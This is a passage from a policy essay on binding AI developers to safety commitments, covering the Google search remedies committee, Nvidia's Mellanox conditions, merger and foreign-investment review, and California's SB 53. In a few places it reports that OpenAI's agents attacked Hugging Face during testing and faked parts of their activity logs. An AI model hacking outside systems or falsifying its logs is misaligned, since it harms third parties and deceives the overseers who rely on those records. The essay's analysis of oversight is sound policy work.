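Chatbots became serious competitors to search engines between the trial and the remedies hearing. Mehta therefore wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to win the chatbot market too. For example, Google cannot require phone manufacturers to install its Gemini chatbot as a condition of getting the Play app store, and its deals to place Gemini on devices can last no more than a year. Companies that qualify for the search data can also use it to serve their own chatbot users. Mehta named OpenAI as one company that would easily keep its status as a qualified competitor.

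The government wanted these terms to cover any Google product that uses generative AI, which could have included Gmail and Photos. Mehta limited them to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. The judgment therefore covers how Google distributes Gemini, but it doesn't require Google to test Gemini for dangerous capabilities.

### A stronger committee on paper

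Google's committee has five members and a wider range of skills than Microsoft's, including AI, economics and data security. The DOJ, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one member, and those three chose the other two. Google pays for the committee, as Microsoft did for its own, and paying late is itself a violation.

The judgment, as published by the Justice Department, gives the committee access to Google's algorithms, source code, staff and systems. The committee must report every three months for the first three years. It must also alert the government if Google appears to be evading the judgment's purpose, although Judge Mehta refused to ban circumvention in general.

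In Google's case, unlike Microsoft's, the court can admit the committee's reports as evidence when the government tries to enforce the judgment. Committee members still cannot be compelled to testify. For up to four years after the judgment expires, the government can also sue over a breach that occurred before it expired and ask for at least four more years of compliance.

### The committee's work in 2026

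The judgment called for all five committee members to be appointed within 60 days. Mehta appointed the first three on 21 January 2026: Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, as chair; Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL; and John Abowd, a Cornell economist whom Google had chosen. The two sides then argued about pay. According to PYMNTS, Google wanted part-time posts with pay closer to that of expert witnesses.

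The three could not start work until they had signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until 30 March. They also needed an agreement on source code. Google sent its first draft on 14 April, and the two sides had not finished it by 4 May, according to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The committee asked on 2 April to interview a Google security expert, and a month later Google had not named one.

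Some of the delay was administrative, because the committee had to set up a company, hire an accountant and a head of human resources, and buy a web domain. KGI, a Georgetown University institute, published *Designing the Technical Committee*, a blueprint for forming and running the committee, in April 2026, when the first three members had only just begun. Mehta later approved the last two members, the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

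The next dispute was over whether Google could read the business plans that rivals must give the committee when they apply for data. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, objected to this, and Google replied that it could not challenge decisions without seeing the evidence behind them. In June Mehta said Google deserved more information but worried about a "battle royale" over the committee, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in August the parties were still settling whether courts could make the committee's staff testify and where those staff could work afterwards. In late October Google complained that the government's proposed measures went further than the court had intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

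The simpler terms, which did not depend on the committee, took effect much faster. The restrictions on Google's contracts have applied since 3 February 2026, and Google told the government that month that it had taken all the steps needed to comply.

### The appeals

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government and the states want the court to uphold that finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say that without that reversal, Google could use its illegal profits to buy future default positions (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To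 Be Default*).

Both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Mehta has refused to pause the remedies during the appeal, but the government must give 45 days' notice before any rival receives data or search results, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that even a fully working judgment would be too weak. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. In September another judge also declined to break up Google's advertising technology business after finding an illegal monopoly there.

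After a trial, a judge can impose stricter terms than the company would accept, but the company can appeal, which could overturn the whole judgment, including the committee. OpenAI has no such appeal because it agreed to its conditions, but it also helped write them.

### Six years measured in model releases

Mehta chose a six-year term partly because he expected the committee to take a year to set up. A year may be tolerable in search, where Google's dominance has lasted two decades, but AI developers replace their best models much faster. In 2025 Anthropic released at least five major models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. At that pace, the count for a single developer under a judgment with Google's timetable would be roughly as follows.

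| Stage in the Google case | Time since the judgment | Models released at five a year |
|---|---|---|
| First three members appointed | 47 days | 0 or 1 |
| Those three begin work | 115 days | 1 or 2 |
| Two seats still empty on 4 May 2026 | 150 days | 2 |
| Earliest date the government expected rivals to get data | About 1 year | 5 |
| Judgment expires | About 6 years and 2 months | 31 |

About one model in six would come out before the committee's main work had begun. If the delay were as long as Microsoft's, which ran from August 2002 to the May 2006 agreement to rewrite the documentation, about 19 models would. These figures are rough because some releases are minor updates and the pace may change. But a slower pace would not help much, since the first year would still be a sixth of the term.

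Extending a decree is a poor remedy for late compliance with AI safety commitments, because testing a new model in year seven does nothing about an untested model that the developer released in year one. A longer decree does repair some of the harm from late Windows documentation, since a company that receives it three years late can still build a server and compete.

A safety condition could avoid the problem by forbidding major releases until the committee is working, so that the developer would want it to start quickly. A regulator reviewing a merger or restructuring can go further and require the company to agree on the members, their pay and the confidentiality terms before the deal closes, while delay still hurts the company.

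### The access a safety committee would need

Source code was the right thing to show Microsoft's committee, because engineers could compare it with the documentation. It would reveal much less about an AI model, because nobody can read the weights like a program. To check a promise to test models and contain their risks, a committee would need access to:

- the model itself, including versions without the usual safeguards, and enough computing power to run its own tests
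- complete records of the developer's tests, including abandoned runs, and proof that it released the same version it tested
- a list of every powerful model in training or internal use
- logs from the systems that isolate and monitor models during tests
- staff at all levels, without managers in the room
- the release schedule, early enough to finish a test before launch

The third and fourth items would cover internal tests, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack. The committee could work much as Microsoft's did, by repeating a sample of the developer's tests and checking whether the results match.

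Google wanted rivals to requalify for its data every year, while the government preferred to audit them when it suspected a problem. Mehta sided with Google because "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight", and a company that misused the data could do serious harm before an audit caught it. This is also a good reason to check an AI model in advance if it could help someone build a weapon.

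Giving a committee this much access to an AI model creates a security risk, because a copy of the weights would be valuable to thieves and foreign governments. An office inside the company, like the one Microsoft's committee had in Redmond, would let members test the model without removing it from the premises. They would also need the right to show their findings to the regulator and to a judge, as Google's committee can.

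Recruiting members for an AI safety committee may be harder than drafting its powers. Under the rules proposed in August, members and staff of Google's committee would need special approval to join Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft or several other AI companies within a year of leaving. An AI safety committee would need a similar rule to stay independent, but many of the engineers best able to test frontier models work for those companies or hope to.

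## Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, and AI deals that need no approval

Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier AI models, agreed in 2019 to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. Unlike Microsoft and Google in their antitrust cases, Nvidia was seeking permission for a deal, and it needed China's approval because Mellanox had sales there. The conditions Nvidia accepted, as China interpreted them, came to require something that US law forbade.

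### What Nvidia promised

China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), took about a year to approve the deal. It found that Nvidia had at least 95% of the Chinese market for AI processors and that Mellanox had at least 80% of the market for one kind of networking equipment, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020). The two companies did not compete with each other, but SAMR was concerned that the merged company would use its strength in one market to force customers' choices in the other.

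SAMR cleared the purchase in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. The public ones required Nvidia to:

- sell its processors and Mellanox's equipment separately to customers who wanted only one of them
- keep supplying both to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- keep both working with other companies' hardware
- keep some of Mellanox's communication software open source
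- protect other manufacturers' confidential information, partly by separating the staff of the two businesses

Nvidia also had to let customers stockpile up to a year's supply. SAMR had never imposed such a duty before, and Akin Gump thought it was partly a precaution against tighter US export restrictions.

The conditions last until SAMR removes them, whereas a US consent decree normally ends unless someone acts to extend it. Nvidia had to wait six years before it could apply to have the conditions lifted, and SAMR decides based on market conditions, according to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025). Nvidia became eligible to apply in April 2026, and the conditions remain in force, according to Stan's *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (2026).

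One of the secret terms came out in December 2026. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that the company had promised not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), he said Chinese regulators did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get. CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) reported that Nvidia waited more than three years to tell investors about a 2020 agreement with Beijing, and that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around US export controls.

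### The collision with US export controls

In August 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 the US restricted those too. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20.

SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antitrust law and the Mellanox conditions. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) noted that SAMR did not say which condition Nvidia had broken. Nvidia (2026) told investors that the finding concerns the weaker chips. According to the company, SAMR held that Nvidia "discriminated unfairly" against Chinese customers by obeying US export controls.

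Whether Nvidia could comply after August 2022 depends on what "non-discriminatory" meant. If Nvidia only had to treat Chinese customers the same as one another, it could argue that it complied by offering them all the same weaker chips. If it had to treat them as well as customers elsewhere, it could not comply without breaking US law. The negotiators could have dealt with this in 2020 by agreeing what would happen if another government prohibited a sale. An AI developer could face the same conflict if one government made it promise to share a model for testing and another restricted the model's export.

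Calcalist's *China rules Nvidia violated antitrust law in Mellanox case* put the possible fine at 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue. The fine would be $1.3 billion to $13 billion if based on Nvidia's worldwide revenue of about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, or at most about $1.7 billion if based on its Chinese revenue alone.

SAMR had still not published a final decision in December 2026, almost 15 months after the preliminary one. The case had meanwhile become part of a trade truce. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would take steps to end its antitrust investigations of US chip companies.

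### Law enforcement or trade leverage?

There is a reasonable case that SAMR was enforcing its conditions. Nvidia had accepted a duty to supply China, its Chinese customers got worse chips than its American customers, and both sides had reason to expect export controls when they signed. SAMR spent months interviewing the parties and gathering legal opinions, according to a news report quoted in Briefly's *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws*. SAMR was also paying more attention to merger conditions generally. The law firm Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), a review of Chinese antitrust in 2025, lists closer supervision of compliance among the main developments and says that new conditions focused on continuity of supply to China.

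The timing suggests that tensions with the US influenced SAMR's case against Nvidia. SAMR opened the case a week after the US announced tougher controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and Lim (2024), in *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’*, connected the case with Trump's coming return to office. By then, Nvidia had been selling weaker chips in China for about two years. SAMR announced its finding while US and Chinese officials were negotiating in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). Duong (2025), in *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws*, cited a report that SAMR had reached its conclusions weeks earlier and held them back.

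China's treatment of later chips is even harder to explain as enforcement of a supply duty. The US licensed some H20 sales from August 2025 and some sales of the better H200 from February 2026, but according to Nvidia, the Chinese government restricted them. A regulator that wanted Chinese customers to have these chips would be unlikely to welcome those restrictions.

Both readings are probably partly right. Nvidia may well have broken the conditions as SAMR understands them, while trade policy explains when SAMR acted and why it has not finished. Either way, an open case lets China threaten Nvidia with a penalty without having to justify one. The threat has lost some force now that Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from selling AI chips to Chinese data centres, because conditions that rely on access to a market are less effective once the company has lost that access.

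### How often an AI developer needs permission

China could impose conditions because Nvidia bought all of Mellanox in an ordinary acquisition. Frontier developers often get what they want from another company without such an acquisition.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection and most of its staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. That August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hired its founders. The US notification rules for large mergers cover purchases of shares or assets, but hiring people is not a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as one. Antitrust agencies can still investigate such a deal afterwards, but by then it has been completed and they cannot delay it.

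| Deal | Who looked, and with what power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection (2024) | UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), under merger law | Cleared in September 2024 |
| Google and Character.AI (2024) | US Justice Department (DOJ), reportedly, under antitrust law | No public action |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | CMA, under merger law | In March 2025 it decided that it had no power to review the partnership |
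| Nvidia and Groq (2025) | DOJ, under antitrust law | Inquiry reported in September 2026 |
| SpaceX and xAI (2026) | No merger agency announced a review | Completed |
| Anthropic's share offering (November 2026) | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under disclosure law | Completed |

None of these deals produced a safety condition that anyone has made public.

The CMA went furthest, deciding that Inflection's team, together with its know-how and the licence, was enough of a business to make Microsoft's deal a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Regulators can therefore treat hiring deals as mergers if their law is flexible enough. The European Commission also saw the deal as a merger, but dropped its review after an EU court limited its power to take cases that the referring member states could not review themselves.

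The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI lasted about 15 months, and by its end Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Under UK law, a company that already has "material influence" over another creates a new merger if it gains actual control. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since gained control, so it could not review the partnership or attach conditions to it.

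The DOJ is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, to avoid merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). In the $17 billion deal, Nvidia took a licence and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross (Kitson, 2026, *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*). If the DOJ concludes that such deals are effectively mergers, developers will have to seek approval more often.

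SpaceX's purchase of xAI may not have needed a merger filing. Elon Musk ran both companies, and the US notification rules exempt deals between companies under one person's control. xAI did not need a regulator's consent in 2024 to give up its status as a benefit corporation, which had given it a legal duty to consider the public.

Anthropic did have to go through the SEC before it could sell shares to the public. But the SEC reviews whether a company has told investors enough, not whether its business is safe or its shares are a good investment. A prospectus must state that the SEC has not approved the shares. The agency could ask Anthropic to explain the risks of its models more fully, but it could not make a safety test a condition of the offering.

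A frontier developer usually doesn't need a regulator's approval to train and release a model, raise money from American investors or rewrite its safety framework. OpenAI's restructuring was unusual because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so no attorney general had a similar decision to make about its share offering.

### What a competition authority can ask for

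Even when a developer needs merger clearance, the conditions normally have to address a harm to competition. In October 2026, for example, the DOJ was reviewing how Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, could affect competition (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* mentioned concerns about pressure on customers.

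If the DOJ feared that Nvidia would favour its own chips, it could require Hugging Face to keep supporting rival chips. It would have much more trouble requiring Hugging Face to screen the models it hosts for knowledge of bioweapons. Screening might be a good idea, but it would address a danger that exists whoever owns the platform.

Regulators can sometimes protect another public interest by protecting competition. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission made it keep users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years, with a trustee to monitor compliance. This protected privacy, but the Commission required it on the grounds that the data would have made Google even harder to compete with in advertising.

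A similar argument might apply to AI safety if two developers competed for cautious customers by testing their models more thoroughly, since a merger between them could weaken that competition. But the obvious remedy would be to block the merger, because requiring particular tests would not restore the competition.

Chinese law is looser because it allows SAMR to consider a merger's effect on national economic development as well as on competition. This helps explain a condition letting customers stockpile chips.

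### Security agreements with foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, looks for risks to national security. It can review foreign takeovers of US companies and some smaller foreign investments in sensitive technology. It can negotiate a security agreement as a condition of clearance. Such agreements may require a government-approved security officer, outside monitors or auditors, limits on who can see data, and prompt reporting of breaches.

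T-Mobile, the American phone company controlled by Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 to win clearance for its merger with Sprint. CFIUS later found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty, its largest ever. T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining the two networks, and said the information had never left the law enforcement community.

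The penalty was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue, but CFIUS has since gained the power to impose much larger ones. Since December 2024, the maximum for breaking an agreement has been $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and other measures can raise it further. A breach connected with a $5 billion investment could in theory bring a $5 billion penalty. California's memorandum with OpenAI contains no comparable penalty.

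CFIUS could use such an agreement to protect an AI developer's model weights from a foreign investor, and perhaps from thieves working through one. It would have less basis for imposing a general duty to test models before release, because the security risk has to arise from the transaction. Developers can also often avoid its jurisdiction by giving foreign funds a small stake with no board seat and no access to technical information. In February 2025 the Trump administration said it would move away from open-ended agreements toward specific steps that companies can complete by a set date. A duty to monitor every new model for ten years would conflict with that policy.

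### The danger of political bargains

A regulator that can delay a deal worth billions can get companies to make commitments that no law requires. Anyone who wants regulators to use this power for AI safety has to accept that other officials will use it for other purposes.

Recent US cases give this worry some basis. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC argued that a merger between large agencies would make collusion easier, so the condition had a formal link to competition. It also served a cause that Republican politicians had been promoting for years.

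A month later the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS. The commission judges whether transfers of broadcast licences serve the "public interest". Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. About three weeks before the approval, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview.

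An AI developer could similarly get a merger approved after promising that its chatbot would treat the president more favorably. The developer might call the promise a safety measure, and no competitor would have a clear right to challenge it.

Defenders of conditions can answer that the abuse comes from promises unrelated to the regulator's task and from bargains that nobody else can examine. OpenAI's conditions largely avoid the first problem because they served the charity's own mission. The attorneys general also published the main terms, whereas SAMR hid two of Nvidia's, one of which was revealed only by sworn testimony more than six years later. Review by a judge also helps, although in the Hewlett Packard Enterprise case the judge criticised how the government reached the settlement and still approved it.

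This answer is persuasive, but it rules out most safety conditions. If every condition must relate to the regulator's task, competition authorities can do little about dangerous models, and CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investor. The conditions that remain fall on developers more or less by accident. Because of the legal form its founders chose in 2015, OpenAI must keep a committee that can halt a release, while SpaceX could buy xAI, which builds competing models, without accepting any such duty.

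## California's SB 53 and other laws that make safety frameworks binding

A statute can cover developers that never need a regulator's permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whatever their legal form. SpaceX's AI business therefore has to follow its framework, just as OpenAI does.

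### What SB 53 requires

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, followed it a year later with SB 53, which requires neither.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a framework, and only they face the law's penalties. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a developer could build a very capable model below the computing threshold and have no obligations under the law for that model.

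The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and handles models it uses internally. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the harm counts only if it arises in certain ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

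Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must summarise their risk assessments in that report and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from internal use. A developer may change its framework at any time but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore loosen a rule and release a model under the new version on the same day, without giving the state advance notice.

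### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most reportable incidents involve an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which is reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

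In August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". That is debatable. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The state could have argued that this was reportable deception, but it would also have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

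At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem, because the law includes no systematic check on compliance and leaves the attorney general to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, did investigate the Hugging Face attack, but they needed OpenAI's permission, which an auditor required by law would not have needed. They could examine 18 days of activity, and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective.

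Whistleblowers are therefore important, but SB 53 gives them limited protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and may not punish covered employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who is covered. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but only for an injunction and lawyers' fees, according to *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025).

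Other employees may benefit indirectly. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state law. Breaking a published framework now violates state law, so an engineer who reports it has a stronger claim to protection than before.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. That maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the "large" group, and far less for OpenAI or Google. But the state only has to prove that the developer broke its framework, not that it deceived anyone.

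### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties directly, and developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcement starts |
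|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Publish a framework; register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
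| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; under the Code, also adopt a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 for fines, under the Act's original timetable |

The New York figures come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers and customers may never see them. California plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

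The European penalty is by far the largest. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The EU also presumes systemic risk at a tenth of California's computing threshold. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. To impose a fine, the European Commission would have to show that a developer had broken the AI Act, although a signatory that ignored the Code would find it harder to claim that it had complied with the Act.

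Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists a Michigan bill among the state proposals.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

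A developer has a reason to be careful about what it puts in a legally binding framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. Its older Preparedness Framework remained in force as company policy. Not For Private Gain called the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one.

These are two of the differences between OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*:

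| Situation | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the most dangerous level of ability | OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI must not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no express duty to halt development |
| OpenAI uses a model internally | A model with "high" hacking ability needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use | The risk process covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |

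Both differences matter for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI during testing. The new framework also says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts' input. The older one had firmer language about working with outside testers, but it also let OpenAI decide when their work was warranted.

OpenAI gave a reasonable explanation for having two documents. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and said the new framework explains how it meets specific legal duties. A company that had to defend every ambitious internal policy in court would probably write less ambitious ones. The Preparedness Framework, the older of the two, also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above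 SB 53's thresholds, and it does not depend on how much computing power a model used.

Anthropic made a similar separation in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

The new Frontier Governance Framework is broader in that it covers "harmful manipulation". OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but it brought the risk back because the EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and has not set levels for it, though it has for hacking and weapons.

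The document that SB 53 makes binding no longer contains the promise to halt development. When OpenAI paused some of its training over Astra in August 2026, it was following its Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. SB 53 still prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not safely claim to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, but it could openly drop the promise to halt development.

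### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a developer had broken the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for hacking ability. The Midas Project said the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because the company had not put in place the misalignment safeguards the framework required at that level.

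OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and had tried to clarify it in *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report published with the model.

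The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The framework's main table describes the risks of each ability in one column and the required safeguards in the next. Long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, but the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without that condition. OpenAI could fairly say that the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and that they are pointless if the risk is absent. But if it wanted an exception, it could have written one before the release. Because the requirement covers "internal deployment", the state would have to look at how widely OpenAI had used the model in-house, as well as at the public launch.

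California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026. The caption of the state's November suit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53, but the law could still play a part in that case because an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute.

Three months after the allegation, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework. If the Midas Project was right that the Preparedness Framework was binding in February, OpenAI removed the disputed safeguard from SB 53's coverage without asking permission. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted the change, but the dispute would have given OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to prefer looser wording.

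In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The independent audits and shutdown controls it now wanted resemble those in SB 1047, which it had also opposed. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the attack, but it also had a commercial reason. It was already under investigation, so it had little to lose from stricter rules that would also bind its rivals.

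### Letting developers write the rules

SB 53 sets no particular safety standards for models and requires developers only to explain what they do, as a California Assembly analysis noted. Suppose one developer promises two weeks of outside testing before every release and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If each allows only one week, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. The law therefore rewards vague promises, since a careful developer that makes specific commitments takes on more legal risk than a careless one that does not.

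Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That slightly understates the law, because the plan must cover a list of topics and the developer must explain any changes. But a developer can cover every topic in terms that no judge could enforce.

The case for this approach is that legislators do not know which tests to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective practices, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. It proposes that companies design and disclose their own practices and that the government check their claims. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The Reason Foundation also values disclosure because it leaves room for experimentation.

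This argument has some merit. A fixed list of tests written into a 2023 statute would probably be useless by now, whereas a developer can update its framework in a week. Publication also lets outsiders catch contradictions. The Midas Project could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with the framework only because the framework and the model's documentation were both public.

But so far California has mostly trusted developers rather than checking what they do. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reports of serious incidents. The legislature could keep the law flexible and give developers less reason to be vague by requiring every framework to include at least one measurable commitment on each topic, and by paying auditors to check those commitments. Developers would still choose their tests, but promising "appropriate" testing would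 no longer satisfy the law.

### Federal pre-emption and charity law

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado's AI law has become the test case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws, argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This is true of a president acting alone, but an agency can override state law if Congress has given it the authority.

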